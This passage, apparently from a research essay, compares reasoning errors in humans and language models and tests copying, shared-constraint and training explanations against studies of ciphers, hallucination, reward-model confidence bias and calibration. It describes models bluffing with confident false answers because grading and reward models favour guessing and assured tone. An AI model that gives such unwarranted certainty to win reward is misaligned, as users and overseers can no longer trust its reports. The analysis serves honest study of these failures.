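Human text also includes corrections, textbooks and discussions of famous fallacies. In one well-known problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. They tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Pages about this problem usually explain the mistake, so a model that predicts them well should answer correctly. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica changed the wording of some problems partly because the originals might have been common in the training data. We can't tell from copying alone whether a model will reproduce the error or the correction.

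Some human errors may cancel out when a model learns from many people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of human chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in the data. They attribute this to a setting that makes the model favour its most probable moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that always picks the most probable move will then play the best one every time. If the 60% all make the same mistake, the model will make it every time, and so do worse than the players. Imitation can therefore remove scattered errors while making shared ones, such as the errors psychologists call fallacies, more frequent.

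In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a similar contrast by training small models on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, so training did not filter out the false rule. The contrast also held in models with up to about 3 billion parameters, although one kind of false rule did become less probable relative to the correct solution.

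Frequency mattered a great deal for the consistent rules. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models and withdraws an earlier explanation of the results, but these experiments come closest to varying the share of faulty reasoning in training text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) sets out a similar design for false facts, with shares from 10% to 100%. Applying either result to a human fallacy would require knowing how often the fallacy and its correction appear in the training text.

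The kind of text a prompt resembles also matters. Krestnikov cites work that links truthfulness to the "personas", or characters, that a model learns in pretraining, and other work in which models with conflicting information followed the more formal source. The same base model might commit a fallacy when continuing a forum argument but avoid it when continuing a logic textbook. The form of the question can matter too. By the published percentages, GPT-4 produced 21 fallacies on the 61 problems when the question was open, but endorsed only 12 when asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed.

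Post-training can also favour one of these characters over the others. Rewards for careful answers could lead the model to write like a textbook, but if raters prefer quick, decisive answers, it could write like someone who settles questions too early. In the second case, the fallacy would come from human text, but the rewards would explain why the assistant commits it.

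## The case for causes specific to the way models are trained

Training could also produce errors that are neither copied from human writing nor made unavoidable by limited information. Developers reward a model for predicting text, getting test answers right and giving answers that people prefer. None of these is quite the same as rewarding it for telling the truth or admitting doubt, and under the training account, errors may come from that difference.

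### Predicting text instead of solving the problem

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted language models' mistakes from the problem the models had to solve during training. Griffiths, one of the group, had already taken this approach to people. A system that learned to predict Internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood doesn't affect which answer is right.

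One such task is decoding rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Moving every letter back 13 places decodes any message, whether or not it makes sense. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 coded sentences to decode. Some were ordinary sentences from a news service, and others were scrambled, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the scrambled ones.

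They explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output),

where the first term is how well the output accounts for the coded message and the second is how likely the output is as a piece of text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every output but one, and the second would make no difference. But suppose the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, and the coded letters seem 20 times likelier to stand for "owl" than for "own". If "own" is 1,000 times likelier to follow the words "building a bridge of their", the model should favour "own" by 50 to one.

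GPT-4 did make this mistake. When the team replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. On a rarer cipher, which shifts each letter ten places, GPT-4 sometimes produced an entirely different message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech.

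How often a task appears in text also affects accuracy. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted them with 82% and 80% accuracy, respectively.

These errors don't fit the copying account well. The model's probabilities come from human writing, but it could misread "owl" as "own" without any person having made that mistake. The shared-constraint account explains part of the result better, because any reasoner with imperfect information has good reason to consider what is likely. McCoy and colleagues point out that people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. They did not test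 people on the ciphers, but they suspect that people would depend less on probability than models do, since someone who knows the rule can apply it to any message. On this view, models are peculiar in how strongly they depend on the likelihood of text when a simple rule would settle the answer.

To test GPT-4's confidence, McCoy and colleagues also asked it to rate the difficulty of 15 counting, word-swapping and cipher questions it had failed, on a scale from 1 to 10. It answered 1 every time, and in one reply called counting characters "a straightforward task for a computer program". Counting characters is easy for most programs, but it wasn't for GPT-4. The reply could be a copied claim about computers instead of a judgment about its own performance.

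Systems released after GPT-4 had further training in reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but a difference reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, it was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order when they all began with the same letter. It also produced far more hidden reasoning for some rare tasks even when its accuracy was almost the same. Acronyms made from second letters took much more reasoning than those made from first letters, though it scored 99.9% and 100% on them respectively.

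*Strategy-Induct* (2026) again tested several models on ciphers, including the reasoning models o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its method of generating explicit instructions for a task helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones. We would expect this if the models had learned the common shifts from examples and lacked a general procedure for the rest. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and a model that decodes every message correctly would show no effect of probability on accuracy. The results support only the weaker claim that training in reasoning reduces the influence of the prediction objective but did not eliminate it in o1.

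### How missing knowledge becomes a false answer

Some facts follow no pattern, so a learner that has not seen them cannot work them out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of birthdays. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

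Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors. Their proof compares writing a statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. It has three steps:

1. Make a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random.
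2. Use the language model as the judge. If there are E possible errors, count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E.
3. Compare how often this judge is wrong with how often the model itself writes errors.

The result is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with E. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's own output and the share of real text that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so training should make that correction.

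Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the judge rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

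The inequality holds because both kinds of misjudgment imply that the model writes errors. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above 1/E, and so will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects many valid statements, a large share of the real text lies below that threshold. When δ is small, a similar share of the model's output must also lie below it. There are too few valid statements below the threshold to account for much of that output, so the rest must be errors.

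For facts without a pattern, this leads to a prediction that researchers can check by counting. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in a collection of text appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next birthday someone asks about is missing from the text at about 20% too. A model trained on that text should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once indicate how many others the model has never seen, but they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

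The exact bound subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the data grow. With a million training examples, that term is nearly 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, the term is about 1.5 points, and the guaranteed rate is 18%. Both rates assume that δ is zero.

The proof applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of a body of text, not just to predicting one word at a time, so it is more general than the explanation of the cipher errors. But it depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact was anything the source documents could contain, so a true statement found in none of them would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version lets "valid" mean true, but assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues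 acknowledge that real text contains many and that models repeat them, which is the copying account. They expect this to raise the error rate further.

This part of the argument supports the shared-constraint account, because no learner, human or machine, can know an arbitrary fact it has never encountered. But a person who doesn't know a birthday can say so, and a machine could too. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, though it would predict text badly. Lack of information explains why the model cannot give the right date, but it gives a false one because its training objective requires it to produce answers about as often as its training text does, whether or not it has learned them.

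### Scoring that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Two models might each be able to answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test. If the first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, it scores 60. If the second guesses and gets ten of them right, it scores 70. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 30 false answers and the first gave none.

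A penalty for errors can reverse this order. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, so the guesser in the example would score 40 and the cautious model would still score 60. At 75% the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). The table shows the expected score of answering, compared with zero for abstaining.

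| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 50%, penalty 1 | t = 75%, penalty 3 | t = 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading rules could still rank "I don't know" below a reasonable-sounding answer with a mistake. They argue that separate tests for hallucination would not solve the problem as long as developers compete mainly on benchmarks that reward guessing.

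The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues infer the link from benchmarks to behaviour. They don't report an experiment in which different grading produced a different model. A benchmark score changes a model only if developers train on similar tasks or use the scores to choose between versions. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. If a right answer earns a reward of one and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero, then guessing earns more on average than abstaining during training itself.

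The calculation also explains less about overconfidence than it seems to. It shows why a model would answer, but not why it would say it is 98% sure, because stated confidence doesn't affect the score on a test that grades only the answer. A model could guess every time and still accurately report its chance of being right. The incentive produces false certainty only if graders mark down answers that express doubt, which Kalai and colleagues say right-or-wrong grading does.

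Kalai and colleagues point out that students face the same incentive, guessing on multiple-choice exams and bluffing on written ones. Some exams, such as India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. This parallel fits the training explanation because students and models share a reward rather than a constraint. One difference, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that people learn outside school that admitting doubt can be worthwhile, while most of the tests developers use to judge models resemble exams.

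A student who bluffs in an exam knows that she is guessing and would probably admit it to a friend, so she is not overconfident in the psychologist's sense. The people in Moore and Healy's experiments were too sure even though they had no examiner to impress. If models only bluff, their false certainty resembles how people behave in exams but has a different cause from human overconfidence.

### Rewards for sounding sure

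A preference for confident answers could affect stated confidence more directly than grading does. A second model, the *reward model*, scores the assistant's answers. It is trained on data that shows which answers people chose but not why, so any feature that the chosen answers tend to share, such as length or an assured tone, can raise the score even if it had nothing to do with the choice.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards to answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers from a standard test set, each with a better and a worse answer, and added a confidence score to each answer, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave the higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even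 when the answer was the worse one in its pair. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than before.

If "Confidence: 9" scores better than "Confidence: 5" whatever the answer, training on these scores will teach the assistant to give a 9. Leng and colleagues tested two models on common-sense questions before and after this kind of training. The models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before the training and mostly near the top afterwards.

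It is less clear that the bias comes from human raters. Leng and colleagues tested reward models, not people, and note that the usual preference data contain few requests for a confidence score or answers that state one, so the reward models must have learned the preference indirectly. They may have learned that raters like an assured tone and extended this to confidence scores. But developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the association between high numbers and good answers might also come from pretraining.

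Preference training did not always make calibration worse. In Leng and colleagues' figures for Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons, although they summarize their results as showing that calibration got worse. One reason for the fall is that accuracy improved. On school mathematics problems, for which the model reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. The calibration errors suggest that the model's average stated confidence on these problems was already about 98% before preference training and rose only to between 99% and 100%. Most of its overconfidence on them must therefore have come from an earlier stage of training.

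A variation on the experiment gives the reward explanation better support. Ordinary preference training seldom asks for a confidence score, so a bias in how the reward model treats such scores has little effect. When Leng and colleagues added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-question prompts and kept the biased reward model, calibration error was higher than after ordinary preference training in nine of the 12 comparisons. Calibration error fell when they used a corrected reward model, which favoured high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. On one set of science questions, the error was 6.8 points after ordinary training, 9.6 with the added requests and the biased reward model, and 2.7 with the corrected reward model. These results show that the reward can raise or lower stated confidence, but not that it is the main source of commercial assistants'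 confidence.

### Calibration before and after post-training

If post-training causes overconfidence, base models should be better calibrated than the assistants built from them. In 2023, OpenAI published an early comparison for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probability for an answer closely matched how often that answer was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

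Later studies find the same in open models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared seven models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families with their base versions on difficult multiple-choice questions. Calibration error was 2 to 7 points in the base models and 33 to 66 points after post-training. In the largest Gemma model, calibration error rose from 4 points to 48 while accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, so greater knowledge does not explain the change.

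*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Across six models, average calibration error was about 6 points in the base versions, 19 in the post-trained versions without the chat format and 22 with it, so post-training accounted for most of the increase. The effect varied widely between models, with the error rising from 6 points to 11 in the larger Llama model and from 6 to 42 in the smaller Gemma.

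The type of post-training seems to matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small language model. The base version and one trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on preferences was not. The study relates this to how each stage scores the model. Pretraining and training on examples both use a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, but preference training does not.

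Rewarding a model for correct answers can break its calibration. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right earns an average reward of 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the first answer earns 0.60. Reward training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, although that answer has only a 60% chance of being right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Xiao and colleagues, who describe a similar effect of preference training, in which a model ignores alternatives that might be correct.

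By the measure these comparisons use, the second model is overconfident by 40 points. But someone can always bet on the favourite in a two-horse race without believing it is certain to win. Similarly, after reward training, the probability that a model gives an answer partly reflects a policy about what to say, so it is no longer a straightforward measure of belief. A loss of calibration in answer probabilities therefore does not establish a human-like error.

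Asking models how sure they are is closer to how psychologists test people, and by this measure the contrast between base and post-trained models is weaker. When the same six models gave a percentage for each answer option, the average calibration error was about 61 points in the post-trained models with the chat format, but already about 39 in the base models. Base models may be bad at following such a request, or they may imitate the confident tone of their training text. Post-training increased the error in all six models, but it cannot have caused the error already present in the base models.

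Base models' answer probabilities are not always calibrated either. In the study of Mistral and other models, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. Post-training also doesn't always lead to overconfidence, since Anthropic's system was nearly calibrated in the audit described earlier. The comparisons between base and post-trained models suggest that post-training causes at least part of the overconfidence in many open models, but how much depends on the developer's methods and on how researchers measure confidence.

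### Do the same causes widen conclusions?

There is less evidence that training causes over-generalisation. Peters and Chin-Yee suggested that raters prefer broadly applicable answers, but the reward-model experiments varied stated confidence, not the breadth of claims. A summary without qualifications may sound more confident, so the same reward could favour both overconfidence and over-generalisation, but this would need a separate test.

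Right-or-wrong grading could even work against over-generalisation. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be safer. A grader with an exact answer key gives credit for a correct date but none for the season. This encourages claims more precise than the model's information supports, whereas the summary of the dulaglutide trial was less precise than its source.

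The prediction objective is a more plausible cause. Just as GPT-4 replaced "owl" with "own", a model summarizing a trial might replace an unusual, heavily qualified finding with a more familiar phrase, such as "an effective and safe treatment option". But the models in the cipher experiments had trouble reading the messages, whereas a medical abstract is plain text. Researchers could test the idea by asking models to summarize findings with equally important qualifications, some common in medical writing and some rare, and counting how often the models omit each kind.

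## What each account predicts

Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, compared human and artificial cognition across 363 articles and concluded that they "seem to operate through comparable mechanisms", partly because both are vulnerable to biases. But the copying and training accounts also allow for human-like biases, without any shared mechanism. To choose between the accounts, researchers need observations that are more likely under one than another.

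### Correlation and common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave an exact form to the inference from coincidence to common cause in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. His principle applies to two events, A and B, that occur together more often than chance would produce:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

If neither event causes the other, the principle holds that an earlier event C caused both and meets four conditions, in which the upright bar means "given":

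1. P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
2. P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
3. P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
4. P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

When the first two conditions hold, C *screens off* A from B, which means that once we know whether C happened, learning about A gives us no more information about B. When the other two hold, C makes A and B each more likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors usually eat at the same restaurant. Suppose the restaurant serves tainted food on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on others. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. The correlation disappears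 among nights with tainted food, because both are ill on 64% of them, which is 80% of 80%. If both are ill tonight, the chance that the food was tainted is about 88%. The principle therefore supports a conclusion about the general cause of the pattern, but not certainty about any single night.

Suppose we replace the actors with a person and a model, and the nights with test questions. If the two tend to err on the same questions, the principle implies that we should look for something that affects both. The questions themselves will often be enough to explain the overlap. A long question might overload a person's working memory and also mislead a model for a reason unrelated to memory. Its length would then be a common cause in Reichenbach's sense, although the two errors arise in different ways. A common cause of this kind is compatible with all three accounts.

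The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001) that two quantities can also correlate without a common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over time, from separate causes. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* reprints Sober's figures for eight years. Each quantity is above average in half of those years, the last four. If the two were independent, both would be above average in 25% of years, but both are above average in 50%.

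Defenders of the principle reply that the sea level in one year is close to the level the year before, so the eight years are not independent draws and their frequencies are a poor guide to any underlying probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that the same objection might exclude Reichenbach's own example, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow.

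It is too easy to defend the principle by supposing a hidden common cause. San Pedro discusses a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues, which shows that for any finite set of correlations, one can mathematically add events that screen them off. The theorem doesn't show that the added events correspond to anything real. So the fact that we can describe a common cause that fits the data is little evidence that one exists.

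Sober's example applies to comparisons between successive models. In the card-problem experiments described earlier, both correct answers and human-like fallacies became more common from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate whatever their causes, so the two increases don't show that one produced the other or that a single change produced both.

### Counting matching mistakes

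Sober prefers to compare how probable the evidence would be under rival hypotheses. Sober and Steel (2015) do this in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* with the *law of likelihood*. By this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it does so.

Suppose two reasoners both err on ten questions, each with four wrong options, and choose the same wrong option on seven of them. If their errors are independent and the wrong options are equally tempting, the errors will coincide a quarter of the time. Suppose errors with a common source coincide 70% of the time. The probability of exactly seven matches is then

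- with a common source, 120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ = 26.7%
- with independent errors, 120 × 0.25⁷ × 0.75³ = 0.31%

where 120 is the number of ways to choose which seven of the ten questions match. The data favour a common source by about 86 to 1. This does not mean that a common source is 86 times as probable as independent errors. Someone who started out thinking independent errors were 100 times as probable would still think them slightly more probable after seeing the data.

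The calculation also treats the questions as separate pieces of evidence. If all ten were versions of one trick, seven matches might be little stronger evidence than one.

Independent reasoners' errors can easily coincide more than a quarter of the time. If 70% of wrong answers go to one tempting option and 10% to each of the other three, two independent reasoners who both err will choose the same wrong answer 52% of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). The same seven matches would then favour a common source by only about 2 to 1.

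Real tests contain tempting wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Tempting options don't explain that figure well, because the other models faced the same options. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but agreement this close is strong evidence that their answers have a common source.

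Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare pairs of models while accounting for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They estimate the chance of a match on each question from how often the other models in their study choose the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs agreed more often than this estimate predicts. The excess was about 17% of the largest possible excess for pairs whose writing was most alike, by a measure based on file compression, and about 9% for pairs whose writing was least alike.

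This correction is less suitable for comparing models with people. If all the models have learned the same error from the same text, that error raises the estimated chance of a match, so the correction treats as chance the agreement that the accounts are meant to explain. People and models may both favor an option because they face the same limit, or because the models were trained on what people wrote about it.

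Even a perfect count of matching wrong answers could not distinguish the shared-constraint account from the copying account. If both predict a 70% chance of a match on each question, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, whether there are ten questions or a thousand. Matches are evidence against the null view and the simplest version of the training account, in which people and models choose their wrong answers independently.

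### Useful and useless similarities

When two species share a trait, biologists similarly have to work out whether the species inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Darwin wrote in the *Origin of Species* that adaptive traits are "almost valueless to the systematist" who wants to trace ancestry. *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of sharks and dolphins. Their torpedo shape helps large predators move through water, so we would expect both to evolve it even if they were unrelated. People and monkeys both have tailbones, but people have no use for theirs, so the similarity would be a strange coincidence unless both inherited the tailbone from a common ancestor.

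A formula from Sober and Steel shows how much difference this makes, and it can be adapted to reasoning errors. Let *p* be the probability that a model would make an error without copying it, and *f* the probability that it copies whatever people do. If people make the error and the model does too, the ratio in favour of copying is

1 + f × (1 − p) / p.

Suppose the model copies a human error half the time. Copying makes the error only 1.5 times as likely if the model would have made it half the time anyway, but about 50 times as likely if the model would otherwise have made it 1% of the time.

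When people and models share an arbitrary error, such as stating confidence in multiples of five, this favours the copying account, because a machine gains nothing from the habit. A shared error that is a good solution under a limit is much weaker evidence of its source. For example, the Bayesian sampler's pull towards 50% improves estimates from small samples, so people and models could each arrive at it separately.

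Useful traits can still be good evidence of common ancestry. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, which biologists regard as strong evidence that they are related. Sober and Steel explain that natural selection can also stop a trait from changing once it is in place. In the formula, this raises *f* even if *p* stays the same. Post-training might similarly preserve a shortcut that a model copied from people, because the shortcut usually leads to right answers. A shared error that comes from a useful shortcut therefore doesn't rule out copying, and could even support it if many other shortcuts would have worked equally well.

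Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin reconsidered*, denies that Darwin argued from similarity to common ancestry in the way Sober describes, and sees serious limitations in the argument itself. The formula doesn't depend on what Darwin thought, but using it requires values for *p* and *f*, which are hard to estimate for a reasoning error.

It is also hard to know which errors are useless. Anchoring seems less arbitrary once we count the effort that further thought would take. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that the card-problem fallacy is a by-product of a useful procedure. If they are right, finding the fallacy in a model is weaker evidence of copying than it first seems.

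### Tests that separate the accounts

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing a suspected cause and seeing whether the error changes. The table gives each account's predictions, if any, for seven tests. A test cannot support an account that makes no prediction about its result.

| Test | Shared-constraint account | Copying account | Training account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner trained without human text | The error appears if the learner faces the same limit | The error does not appear | The error appears if the learner has the same objective or rewards |
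| A change of pretraining or of post-training | No change as long as the limit stays the same | The error follows the human text; rewards can only make it more or less frequent | The error follows the objective, rewards or grading |
| A corpus with the human error removed | The error persists | The error fades | The error persists |
| More thinking time | The error shrinks if the limit is on computation, but not if information is missing | Predicts nothing | Predicts nothing |
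| Scoring that penalises wrong answers | The reasoner may answer less often, but its confidence is still too high | Predicts nothing | Bluffing falls, especially if developers train with the new scoring |
| Human populations that differ in the error | People differ where their limits differ; the source of a model's text has no effect | A model errs like the people who wrote its text | Predicts nothing about people; the source of a model's text has no effect |
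| Whether overconfidence and over-generalisation fall together | They do if one limit causes both | Predicts nothing, unless the same passages contain both errors | They do if one reward causes both |

The results come under four headings: "Does model overconfidence match human overconfidence?", "Does model over-generalisation match the human kind?", "Do models and people fail on the same reasoning problems?" and "Experiments that change a suspected cause".

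The most direct test of copying is to remove an error from the training text and see whether the model still makes it. But a filter that deletes every passage about a fallacy would also delete the textbooks that correct it, and would leave the model with less text overall. To control for the smaller amount of text, researchers would need a second model trained after deleting an equal amount of unrelated text. If they removed only the faulty passages and the model still made the error, it might have developed the error from correct examples. That would count against copying, even though the model would still have learned the error from human text.

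Researchers could also vary the text by using differences between human populations. If 60% of people in one country commit a fallacy and 30% in another do, researchers could train two models in the same way, each on text from one country. If models copy the fallacy from text, the first model should commit it more often. Asking one multilingual model the same question in two languages would be easier but less conclusive. A model has usually read much more text in some languages than in others, so a difference between its answers might come from missing information.

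Comparing a model before and after a training stage can help distinguish the training account from the shared-constraints account. If an error appears only after reinforcement learning, and the model has the same knowledge and computation as before, then limits on knowledge or computation are a poor explanation. An error already present in the base model could come from the training text, the prediction objective or the model's limits.

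In the erotetic theory, extra thinking time can prevent a fallacy if the reasoner uses it to ask further questions, but not if the reasoner only repeats the original steps. Richardson and colleagues cite a proof by Koralus that reasoning approaches the correct standards as the reasoner asks more of these questions. The copying account predicts nothing about extra time because the longer text could resemble a textbook that corrects the mistake or an argument that defends it. The training account predicts nothing unless we also know how the rewards trained the model to use the time.

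Penalties for wrong answers can show whether a reasoner is as confident as she claims. Suppose someone estimates a quantity and is penalized three times as much for each unit above the truth as for each unit below it. She should deliberately choose a low figure, one she thinks has a 25% chance of being too high. If her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, she should lower her estimate by 6.7 units. If she believes her standard deviation is only 5, she will lower it by 3.4. The size of the adjustment reveals how precise she thinks her judgment is without anyone asking her. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* used people's adjustments to such penalties in this way and found that they adjusted less than their actual knowledge justified.

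The same test could work on models. A model that only bluffs has accurate information about its own uncertainty, so it should adjust fully once the penalty is stated and it has a reason to avoid it. A model that underestimates its uncertainty will adjust too little, as people do. This test would not show whether the underestimate came from text, rewards or missing information. Changing the scoring during training is a stronger test of the training account, because it alters the suspected cause instead of the conditions under which the model answers.

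The last row of the table needs care. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* stresses that the forms of overconfidence occur at different times and in different ways, so over-generalisation might fall together with overprecision but not with overestimation. Over-generalisation and overconfidence could also both seem to fall because developers taught a model to add "may" and "in some patients" to everything it writes. The model would then make narrower claims and state lower confidence even where the evidence justified a broad claim or high confidence. To detect this, researchers would have to include cases in which a confident, general conclusion is correct. They should also compare versions of one model that differ in a single respect, because two errors may decline from one year's models to the next for unrelated reasons.

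### Several causes at once

A single test can mislead when more than one account is partly right. If A and B have two common causes, holding one cause fixed will usually leave some correlation between A and B (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Suppose half the questions in a test concern obscure subjects and, independently, half have a wrong answer that is common in human text. A person and a model each have a 10% chance of error on questions with neither feature, 40% on questions with one and 70% on questions with both. On the obscure questions, each is wrong 55% of the time. If their errors on these questions were independent, both would be wrong on 30.25% of them, but both are wrong on 32.5%. This correlation remains because only some of the obscure questions have a common wrong answer, and it disappears only when both features are held fixed. Someone who had considered only obscurity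 might mistake the remaining correlation for proof that obscurity was not a cause.

Causes can also depend on each other. Suppose models learn an error from human text but seldom make it unless training rewards decisive answers. The error rate might be 50% with both the faulty text and the rewards, and 10% if either is missing. Removing either one would then lower the rate by 40 points, so each would seem to account for the whole increase, and adding the two effects together would count the same increase twice.

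In another case, either cause alone might be enough to raise the error rate to 50%. Removing only the faulty text or only the rewards would then have no effect, so researchers who tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. To distinguish these cases, they would have to train four models: one with both suspected causes, one with neither, and two with one cause each.

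## Does model overconfidence match human overconfidence?

In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Dorst found this hard-easy effect when he asked 200 Americans which of two large cities had more people, and how sure they were on a scale from 50% to 100%. On the hard pairs, where fewer than 75% of the answers were right, average confidence was 75.1% and accuracy was 45.2%. On the easy pairs, confidence was 84.7% and accuracy was 92.1%.

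### Eleven models and six sets of questions

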